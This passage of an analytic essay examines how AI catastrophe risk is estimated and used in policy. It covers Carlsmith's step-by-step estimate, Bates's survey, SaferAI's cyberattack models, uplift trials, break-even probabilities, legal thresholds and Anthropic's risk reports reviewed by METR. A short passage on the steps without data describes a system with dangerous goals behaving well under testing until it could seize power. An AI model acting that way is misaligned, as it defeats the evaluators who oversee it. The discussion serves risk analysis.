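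There are also good arguments for estimating each step separately. Carlsmith points out that a single overall guess can hide how many things have to happen, and that some outcomes do require many. Finding a bias in one method doesn't show that another is better. Separate steps also make disagreements more specific. Two people who put the risk at 1% and 20% may find that they differ only over whether governments would react in time to early accidents, which is much easier to argue about.

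Carlsmith tested whether the number of steps mattered by reducing his argument to three premises, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%. This again gave about 5%. The test is weak because he already knew his first answer and had tried to keep the versions consistent.

Asking other people to estimate both the steps and the total would be better. For the essay *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Alex Bates surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in the subject. Bates adapted Carlsmith's steps and asked respondents to assume that someone invents artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with broadly human-level abilities. Multiplying the average answers gave an 18.7% chance that an out-of-control AGI causes a catastrophe. When asked for that chance directly, respondents gave an average of 23.2%. Among the 14 who considered themselves at least marginally expert, the figures were 29.6%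 and 39.1%.

The direct answers are a quarter to a third higher, as the critics would predict. But the group is small and self-selected, and its members differ from each other by much more than that. Multiplying steps probably lowers the total somewhat, but nothing in this survey suggests that it lowers the total tenfold.

### Bates's 1.6%

The same survey produced a far lower number, which became the essay's headline. To allow for uncertainty about each step, Bates had a computer pick a random respondent's answer separately for each of the six steps, multiply the six answers, and repeat this 5,000 times. The method comes from a 2018 paper in which Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord tried to explain why nobody has detected alien civilisations.

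The results are lopsided because a low answer at one step shrinks the total by a larger factor than a high answer raises it. Six steps at 60% each multiply to 4.7%. If one step falls to 10%, the total drops sixfold to 0.8%, but if one rises to 100%, the total reaches only 7.8%. Just over half of Bates's 5,000 results were below 3%, while about 5% were 50% or higher.

Bates summarised these results with a geometric mean of 1.6%. The arithmetic mean, or ordinary average, was about 9.6%. The choice between them mattered because Bates wrote the essay for a contest run by the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund that had named 3% as a figure low enough to change its plans substantially.

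To see which is right, suppose the risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 50%. The ordinary average is about 25%. For the geometric mean, Bates's method converts the probabilities to odds of 1 to 999 and 1 to 1, multiplies the odds, and takes the square root. This gives odds of about 1 to 32, or a probability of about 3%.

As with the two urns of marbles, someone who doesn't know which risk applies should act on the ordinary average, 25%. The geometric mean, 3%, isn't the chance of anything here.

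Geometric means are better suited to pooling several people's forecasts of the same event, because they reflect the difference between 99% and 99.99%, which barely affects an ordinary average. But Bates describes the 5,000 results as worlds we might be living in, so the ordinary average is the right one here. If 5% of those worlds have a risk of at least 50%, as the essay's own figures indicate, they alone contribute at least 2.5 percentage points to the overall risk, which is more than 1.6%.

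Mixing answers at random also lowers the result. Suppose one person gives each of the six steps 20% and another gives each 90%. Their totals are 0.006% and 53%, which average about 27%. If a computer mixes their answers at random, the average falls to 2.8%, because most mixtures contain answers from both people. Real answers are less extreme, but the effect also appears in Bates's data. Multiplying each respondent's own six answers gives a geometric mean of about 2.3% and an ordinary average of about 17%. Bates acknowledges that the method is "incredibly brittle" when the steps are correlated.

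So the survey doesn't support the essay's claim that the actual risk is almost ten times lower than most experts think. At most, it shows that respondents' views are compatible with a good chance of very low risk and a small chance of very high risk.

If the risk is either tiny or enormous, a government would gain more from finding out which it is than from preparing for something in between. In the survey, the experts and the full group gave similar answers to most steps, but the experts put the chance that a misbehaving AGI could grow powerful enough to disempower humanity at 76% on average, compared with 57% for the full group. Bates therefore recommends more research on whether people could contain such a system.

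### Adapting reactor methods to AI

Since 2025, several groups have tried to estimate AI risk using engineering methods. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) proposes a version of PRA for general-purpose AI. The paper explains that the method used for reactors doesn't carry over directly, because nobody can yet divide a neural network into parts like pumps and valves, each with a known failure rate. Developers also keep changing these systems, and a capable system might fail in ways its designers never considered.

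One step-by-step method for calculating AI risk starts from what a system can do, what it knows and what it has access to, and traces how each could lead to harm. Assessors use test results where they have them, but choose the likelihood and severity of each harm by judgement. They pick from broad bands that span orders of magnitude, and write down their evidence and assumptions so that others can check them.

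Broad ranges are a sensible way to avoid excess digits, and they show how imprecise the final estimate may be. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) report in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that Wisakanto's group suggests multiplying three probabilities: that a dangerous capability exists, that someone misuses it if it exists, and that harm follows if someone misuses it. If an assessor can place each of these only between 1% and 10%, the product lies between 1 in a million and 1 in 1,000.

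Murray's group, at the research organisation SaferAI, wants more specific numbers. It estimates the yearly harm from one kind of attack by multiplying four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 gangs each make 40 attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success costs $200,000. The yearly harm is $20 million. If AI raises each factor by half, the harm rises about fivefold, to $101 million. If it raises each by a fifth, the harm roughly doubles. Fairly small disagreements about each factor can therefore lead to a large disagreement about the total.

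*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateur phishing to espionage by leading states. Some of the inputs are measurements. The estimate of risk without AI comes from data on past attacks, which are incomplete because attackers rarely publish their failures and victims often don't disclose attacks. The estimate of AI capability comes from scores on two sets of hacking tasks. When the researchers ran their models in October 2025, the best AI systems had completed 55% of the tasks in one set and 12.5% in the other.

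Linking these measurements takes judgement, because no one has measured how a score of 55% on hacking puzzles affects the number of ransomware gangs or the size of the ransoms they collect. SaferAI asked 43 cybersecurity experts to estimate such effects, and nine agreed to do so. For a single scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses, each expert had to give 50 estimates with ranges, discuss them with the others and then revise them. For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI had an AI model play the parts of five experts, and one human expert looked for implausible answers.

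The group compared the AI's estimates with the human ones for the ransomware scenario. The AI's probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The totals could differ more than tenfold, since cutting just two factors by 70% reduces their product elevenfold.

Some of the individual answers also look like mistakes. One human expert's figure for attackers with AI was a third of the figure without it. The simulated experts sometimes said that a more capable AI would help attackers less. In two of the nine scenarios, the total estimated risk fell when attackers used current AI. Murray and colleagues think this happened partly because the simulated experts believed the tools would hinder skilled attackers, and partly because they gave narrower ranges than the original data, which cut off the highest values and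 lowered the average.

The calculation runs thousands of simulations to carry the experts' uncertainty through to the total. This is better than ignoring the uncertainty, but it adds no evidence about AI, and a smooth curve could easily make a few people's guesses look more authoritative than they are. SaferAI is open about this and advises against using the exact figures for decisions. It hopes that publishing them will let other experts point to the specific figures they think are wrong.

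The models also don't include better defences, and they treat the number of attackers as unrelated to how often attacks succeed. Engineers normally add a term for causes that nobody has listed, but Murray and colleagues set it to zero for simplicity. Carlsmith tried to account for such causes by adding a percentage point or two to his estimate.

These models have one great advantage over Carlsmith's, which is that cybercrime happens often enough for their builders to check their estimates against what happens. If a model predicts that AI will multiply the damage from ransomware by ten and the yearly losses hardly change, its builders will know that something is wrong.

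Another approach, described by Murray's group, relies more on records of actual attacks. Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) drew on more than 12,000 incidents involving AI. They asked experts which steps take up at least a tenth of an attacker's resources, then measured how much AI reduces the resources those steps require. The results show defenders where AI helps attackers most, but not how likely an attack is.

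### Measuring a single step

The most direct way to replace a judgement about AI's effect with a measurement is to run a trial in which some people get help from AI and others don't. Hong and colleagues (2026) did this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. They found that help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether people completed a core set of tasks.

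A result like this can be used directly in a risk calculation. Murray and colleagues describe estimates by Luca Righetti and John Halstead that start from hypothetical trial results, such as how much the chance of an epidemic started by a lone attacker would rise if AI enabled an extra ten in every hundred science students to make a virus as complex as influenza. That ten is a guess until a trial replaces it with an estimate and a margin of error. Given a result like this, anyone who had assumed that AI turned most novices into competent virologists would have to give up that assumption, at least for the models tested.

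However, a trial can find "no significant difference" even when AI has an effect. Suppose a trial of this size (153 people) has two equal groups, and half of the people without AI succeed at a task. The trial would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if AI raised the success rate to about 72%. If just 5% succeed without AI, the rate with AI would have to reach about 20%. The trial would therefore usually miss a doubling from 5% to 10%, which could matter a great deal if many people tried.

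The result also applies only to the models the novices used, and AI has improved considerably since mid-2025. The study did not measure how many people want to start an epidemic, or whether they could obtain materials and avoid being caught. If a calculation has four steps, each uncertain by a factor of ten, measuring one perfectly cuts the total uncertainty from a factor of 10,000 to 1,000.

Murray and colleagues say that trials of this kind would ideally replace expert judgement but are costly and sometimes impossible. For example, researchers can't recruit a leading state's intelligence agency and randomly deny AI to half of its hackers. Trials also can't test systems that don't exist yet, so the group relies on test scores that it can extrapolate.

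### The steps without data

We can check some of Carlsmith's premises by observing whether companies build systems that plan and act, and how much those companies stand to gain. Researchers can also test whether existing systems seek power in particular situations. But no AI system has yet sought power and caused a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. So there are no cases from which to estimate how often damage on that scale would lead to a permanent loss of human control.

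SaferAI intends its method to cover loss of control eventually, but has so far tested it only on cyberattacks. The method takes the rate at which a harm occurs without AI and multiplies it by an estimate of how much AI increases it. For biological weapons, Murray and colleagues note that the lack of recent attacks at least puts an upper limit on the risk. For loss of control to AI, the rate without AI is zero, so the result is zero whatever the multiplier. The modeller would have to supply an absolute figure instead, which again means asking people what they think.

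Trials are also less informative for AI systems than for equipment such as pumps, which work no better when an inspector is watching. Carlsmith worries that a system with dangerous goals could behave well in tests, and for a long time after release, until seizing power became worth the risk of being caught. Good behaviour would then be about as likely from a deceptive system as from a safe one, so it would be weak evidence of safety. Tests that catch a system misbehaving are more informative because they show that the problem exists, though not how far the system would go.

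The missing data affect three of Carlsmith's steps most: how hard it is to build safe systems, whether unsafe ones do enormous damage, and whether that damage ends in permanent loss of control. If his other three steps were certain, his figures for these three would give a risk of about 10%. Moving all three down or up by 20 percentage points would change that to about 2% or 31%.

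## When a number changes the decision

A government deciding whether to require a precaution needs to know whether the risk is high enough to justify the precaution's cost. It may not need to narrow a range as wide as 2% to 31% to find out.

### The break-even probability

Call the cost of a precaution *c*, the loss from the disaster *L*, and the probability of the disaster without the precaution *p*. If the precaution cuts that probability by a fraction *r*, it prevents an average loss of *p* × *r* × *L*. It is worth its cost if:

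*p* × *r* × *L* > *c*, or *p* > *c* / (*r* × *L*)

The right-hand side of the second inequality is the break-even probability. For a precaution that costs 1 unit and cuts the chance of a 1,000-unit loss by a fifth, it is 1 / (0.2 × 1,000), or 0.5%.

In the 2022 tournament, the median estimates of AI extinction risk were 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts. If those were the chances of the 1,000-unit loss, the precaution would prevent an average loss of 0.76 units by the superforecasters' estimate and 6 units by the experts'. It would therefore be worth its cost only if the experts' estimate were used. The table shows the results for other costs.

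| Cost of the precaution | Break-even probability | If the risk is 0.38% | If the risk is 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 units | 0.05% | adopt | adopt |
| 1 unit | 0.5% | reject | adopt |
| 10 units | 5% | reject | reject |

The eightfold gap between the groups changes the decision only for precautions that cost between 0.76 and 6 units. Rounding 0.38% to 0.4% changes none of the decisions in the table, but replacing it with "below 1%" would leave a reader unable to decide whether to take the 1-unit precaution.

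The break-even probability can also be falsely precise, because nobody has measured how far any policy would reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe. If the 1-unit precaution might cut the risk by anywhere from 2% to 40%, its break-even probability could be anywhere from 5% down to 0.25%, a twentyfold range that is wider than the gap between the two groups.

A precaution might increase the risk it is meant to reduce. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, think restricting AI development would probably do this. If they are right, no probability of disaster would justify the restrictions, and a higher probability would be a stronger reason to oppose them. Two people who agree on the probability can therefore want opposite policies if they disagree about whether restrictions would reduce it.

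Narayanan and Kapoor also complain that experts turn vague fears into numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears. That seems a fair description of much of the debate. But a policymaker who compares the estimates with a break-even probability is at least using them as numbers.

### When the estimates fall on both sides

Suppose the precaution costs 4 units and still cuts the risk by a fifth. It then breaks even if the probability of catastrophe is 2%, which lies between the two estimates. The table adds this cost to the average loss that remains.

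| Choice | Total if the risk is 0.38% | Total if the risk is 3% | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 3.8 | 30 | 16.9 |
| Adopt the precaution | 7.04 | 28 | 17.52 |

Someone who gives the two estimates equal weight should narrowly prefer to do nothing. They should adopt the precaution if they give the experts' figure a weight of more than about 62%. For the 1-unit precaution, a weight of about 5% is enough, so a person can think the experts are very probably wrong and still have reason to adopt it.

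Before choosing, a government could pay for research. If a study could establish which estimate was right, the government would do nothing at 0.38% and adopt the precaution at 3%. This would lower the average total from 16.9 units to 15.9, so the study would be worth up to 1 unit. If the precaution cost only 0.1 units, the study would be worth nothing, because neither result would change the decision.

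But few studies could settle the question. Months of argument in the tournament changed neither group's views much, and the short-run results did not support either group's estimate of extinction over the other's. Waiting for a study's results can also make the precaution less effective. If the delay reduced its effect from 20% to 15%, the study would be worth only 0.25 units.

People who think the evidence supports no particular weights need another rule, such as judging each option by its worst expected result. Elga accepted this rule as a reply to his bets, and the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler set it out in 1989 under the name maxmin expected utility. The worst expected loss is 30 units from doing nothing and 28 from adopting the precaution, so you adopt the precaution.

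The trouble is that only the top of the range counts for an ordinary precaution, so whoever decides which estimates are reasonable in effect makes the decision. With a maximum of 3%, this rule would justify paying up to 6 units to cut the risk by a fifth. If someone persuades the government to include the Harvard audience's average of about 50%, the limit rises to 100 units, even if every other estimate stays the same.

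Minimising the largest possible regret gives some weight to both ends of the range. Regret is how much more you lose than you would have lost with the best choice. If you adopt the precaution, your regret is largest when the risk is 0.38%, at 3.24 units. If you do nothing, it is largest when the risk is 3%, at 2 units, so the rule favours doing nothing. With only two options, this rule always gives the same answer as acting on the midpoint of the range, here 1.69%, so it is equivalent to using the kind of single number that people were trying to avoid.

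Under this rule, adding a third option can change your choice between the first two, even if you reject the third. Suppose a drastic measure costs 20 units and removes nine-tenths of the risk. At 3% it has the lowest total, 23 units, so the regret from doing nothing rises to 7 and the regret from the original precaution becomes 5. But at 0.38% the drastic measure has a regret of 16.58, so you reject it. Of the other two, the original precaution now has the lower regret, so you choose it, whereas before you would have done nothing.

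A government could instead look for a policy that does acceptably well across the whole range. If it will accept a total of at most 29 units, only the 4-unit precaution qualifies. Both choices qualify at a limit of 31 and neither does at 27, so the answer depends largely on the limit chosen.

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend this type of policy, which suits a range of estimates and helps even if the risk is negligible. Suppose a security rule costs 1 unit, saves 1.5 units by preventing ordinary data theft, and cuts the risk of disaster by a relative 1%. A government should adopt it whatever the risk. But if the risk is 3%, the average loss from disaster is 30 units, and the rule prevents only 0.3 of them. The reader raised this difficulty in saying that policies must also work if the risk is high. Adopting the security rule is sensible, but the government must still decide whether to adopt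 the 4-unit precaution as well.

Lohn's measures can help show when ignorance affects a decision. In one of his examples, an expert has a Belief of 0.1% in catastrophe and a Plausibility of 99.7%. Even the lower figure is above the 0.05% break-even probability of the cheapest precaution, so the expert can support that precaution despite knowing almost nothing. The break-even probability of the 1-unit precaution lies between the two figures, so they don't settle whether to take it. Lohn warns that Belief and Plausibility do not always bound the probability once an analyst has combined the judgments of conflicting experts, so this test is safer for one expert at a time.

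### Small guesses and huge losses

A loss of 1,000 units is far too small to represent human extinction. If we value each of 8 billion lives at $1 million, which is much less than US agencies use, the loss is $8 quadrillion. Cutting a 0.38% risk by a fifth would then be worth about $6 trillion. Even if the risk were one in a million, the same cut would be worth $1.6 billion.

Narayanan and Kapoor compare such expected-loss calculations to Pascal's wager, the argument that you should believe in God because even a tiny chance of eternal happiness outweighs anything you give up on earth. Some people include all possible future lives in the loss from extinction, which can make the expected loss almost unlimited. Narayanan and Kapoor say that even without future generations, a 1% chance of losing billions of lives would seem to justify drastic measures such as stopping AI development.

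If the loss is infinite, the break-even probability is zero for every precaution that reduces the risk at all, so the calculation gives no guidance. It could justify both halting AI development and racing to build a safe system first.

When the loss is finite, the danger is that the result depends on a guess about a tiny effect of the precaution. Suppose a research project would cut the 0.38% risk by one part in 10,000. On the figures above, the project would be worth about $3 billion, but nobody could tell an effect that small from no effect or a slightly harmful one.

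Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, explained in 2011 why such estimates deserve little weight, in an essay called *Why We Can't Take Expected Value Estimates Literally*. Suppose that the benefits of most projects cluster around zero with a standard deviation of 1 unit. An analyst then estimates a benefit of *X* units for a new project, with a standard error also equal to *X*. If both uncertainties follow bell curves, Bayes' rule gives a revised estimate of:

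*X* / (1 + *X*²)

If an estimate's error grows in proportion to its size, a larger estimate should move you less. An estimate of 1 unit shrinks to 0.5, one of 10 units to about 0.1, and one of 1,000 units to about 0.001.

This is a good reason to distrust the $3 billion, but it depends heavily on the assumption that past projects follow a bell curve. That curve makes the chance of a true benefit above 10 units about 1 in 10<sup>23</sup>, so it almost rules out an exceptional project before anyone looks at the evidence. If a few projects really are thousands of times better than the average, as the eradication of smallpox probably was, large estimates should shrink much less.

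People insure their houses against fire, although the chance of a fire in a given year is well below 1%, so acting on a risk that small is not always a case of Pascal's wager. If the 0.38% estimate were as well supported as a fire statistic, it would be an ordinary reason to spend money. The better objection is that it isn't, which is Narayanan and Kapoor's main argument.

Defenders of numbers reply that governments can't avoid them, because a government that rejects the 1-unit precaution acts as if the risk were below 0.5%. This follows only if the government accepts the other two figures. It may think the risk is 3% but doubt that the precaution would cut it by a fifth, so its choice reveals at most a limit on *p* × *r* × *L*. Writing down all three figures would at least show which one the government doubted.

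### Restricting people on the strength of a guess

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that the state in a liberal democracy should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This argument would apply even if a forecaster happened to be right. Officials who act on a probability must be able to explain it to the public, and they can't if the forecaster has no explanation to give them. This matters most when a policy would burden people heavily and unevenly. Their example is a ban on publishing AI models openly, which would require sacrifices from the people and companies that benefit from open models.

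This is a strong argument against a ban that rests on somebody's p(doom). It is much weaker against funding research, planning for emergencies or requiring companies to report accidents, since these restrict people less. It is also weaker when the break-even probability is low. Officials who want a precaution with a break-even probability of 0.05% only have to convince people that the risk is above 1 in 2,000, not that it is 3%.

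Not everyone would accept even that. The lower quartile of the superforecasters' estimates was so low that Narayanan and Kapoor could not distinguish it from zero on the tournament's graph. But reasonable people can reject a very low estimate too. A company that releases a dangerous system puts people at risk who had no say, and a government that allows the release is also relying on a contested belief. We can presume in favour of freedom and still think that the presumption weakens when one person's freedom endangers others.

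Narayanan and Kapoor do not object to companies using these forecasts for their own decisions. That makes sense if state coercion is the only issue. But a company deciding whether to release a model may be deciding how much risk everyone else will bear, so the public has reason to ask the company for a justification too.

### Limits on risk in law and industry

Some industries already have numerical limits on risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives two examples. In US aviation, a failure that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely should happen at most once in a billion flight-hours. For British nuclear plants, an annual risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

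Unlike a break-even probability, a limit like this doesn't automatically change with the cost of a precaution. It is easier to enforce in aviation than it would be for AI. A common type of airliner flies millions of hours a year, so regulators would soon notice if its true failure rate were a thousand times the limit.

Koessler and colleagues distinguish three kinds of threshold for AI:

- A **compute threshold** is a limit on the computing power used to train a model. The EU's AI Act, for example, imposes extra duties above 10<sup>25</sup> operations.
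- A **capability threshold** concerns what a model can do, such as helping an untrained person to make a weapon.
- A **risk threshold** limits the likelihood and severity of harm. It might say that a model must not raise the chance of a certain amount of damage from cybercrime by more than a certain number of percentage points.

Computing power is easier to measure than capabilities or risk, but it is less closely related to harm. People ultimately care about risk, but nobody can estimate it reliably yet. Koessler and colleagues therefore suggest that companies choose an acceptable level of risk, work out which capabilities would push risk above that level, and base most decisions on tests for those capabilities. They want risk estimates to inform decisions but not determine them. The US reactor regulator took a similar position in 1979, when it allowed its staff to use calculated probabilities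 but not as the main basis for a decision.

The proposal would usefully make a company state how much risk it accepts before it has a finished product to sell. But deriving capability thresholds from risk thresholds requires a model of how a capability leads to harm, and SaferAI's work on cyberattacks shows how much guesswork that involves. A capability threshold still depends on this guesswork, even though it can hide it. Koessler and colleagues also warn that risk thresholds may encourage companies to produce artificially low estimates. The very low figures from reactor manufacturers and Japanese power companies suggest that this danger is serious.

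At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, which they could define by capabilities, safeguards or estimates of risk. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, must define levels of risk in terms of capabilities, but they can choose whether to add risk estimates, in numbers or in words.

US state AI laws define the size of the harm in numbers but describe its likelihood only in words. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, covers a "foreseeable and material risk" of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed the same year would have barred companies from releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least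 $1 billion of damage. There is little reason to expect companies and regulators to agree on what "material" means, given that Sherman Kent's colleagues could not agree on what "a serious possibility" meant.

### Anthropic's thresholds

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, also describes the risk of catastrophe in words, and in February 2026 it reported a "very low" risk that its models would cause one by automating research and development. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the argument and agreed with the conclusion, but found that the evidence in the report did not establish it. Anthropic had relied partly on a small survey about how people used the model, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR said it would probably have disagreed if it had only the report to go on, but other evidence, including its own tests, persuaded it.

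Anthropic published its next report in August. According to a blog post about it, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its rating for the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" and also rated the risk from automated research "low". These words can show that a risk has grown, but not whether it is above or below a break-even probability of 0.5%.

Anthropic does use a number in its threshold for automated research, but it measures the speed of progress, not the chance of a disaster. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic meets the threshold if it sees AI capabilities improving twice as fast as they otherwise would, or expects them to. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even faster progress. Anthropic clarified this definition in April 2026 after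 readers pointed out that the earlier wording was unclear.

The public version of the August report said that progress had accelerated by less than a factor of 2. METR, which had read the private version, calculated from its figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version also said "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR thought "roughly two" would have told readers more. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold in July, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from its models was low. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not crossed it by then.

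"Less than a factor of 2" is falsely precise even though it has no surplus digits, because the evidence could not show whether the true figure was above or below 2. METR's later analysis of benchmark scores put the acceleration at a factor of 1.9, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa notes that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable assumptions about task difficulty gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

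Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as before, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR accepts no payment for its work. That gives readers some reason to trust its judgement, but they still can't check it against the redacted evidence.

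On 10 November 2026 Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. It did not say in the filing which models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when, so the claim is hard to test. Relying on expectations is still reasonable for a warning, because any speed-up visible in finished models began some time earlier.

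Meeting the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* says the company must pursue the relevant goals in its published safety plan. These include keeping records of critical development work, testing its models for dangerous goals and publishing its progress. Anthropic's policy also makes more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, but the company says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

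These steps are a small burden compared with a catastrophe, so they are worth taking even if the probability of one is low, and a false alarm would do little harm. If meeting the threshold meant halting development, a mistake in either direction could be extremely harmful, and it would matter much more whether the true factor was 1.5 or 2.8.

### Decisions that turned on a probability

There does not seem to be a documented case of a government or company approving or stopping an AI system because its estimated probability of catastrophe was above or below a set limit. The Future Fund's 3% figure came close to being such a limit, though only for the fund's own spending, and the fund collapsed in November 2022, within two months of announcing its contest. Compton's limit of three in a million for the atomic bomb would be an earlier example of such a limit, if he ever set it.

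Astronomers do have a threshold that has worked. In January 2025 they estimated a chance of just over 1% that 2024 YR4, an asteroid large enough to destroy a city, would hit the Earth in 2032. The International Asteroid Warning Network issued a warning, as it had agreed years earlier to do at 1%. Astronomers kept tracking the asteroid with telescopes, and the estimate rose to about 3% in February before falling almost to zero within a week. They could calculate the probability from the asteroid's orbit, and at 1% they only had to warn governments and keep watching.
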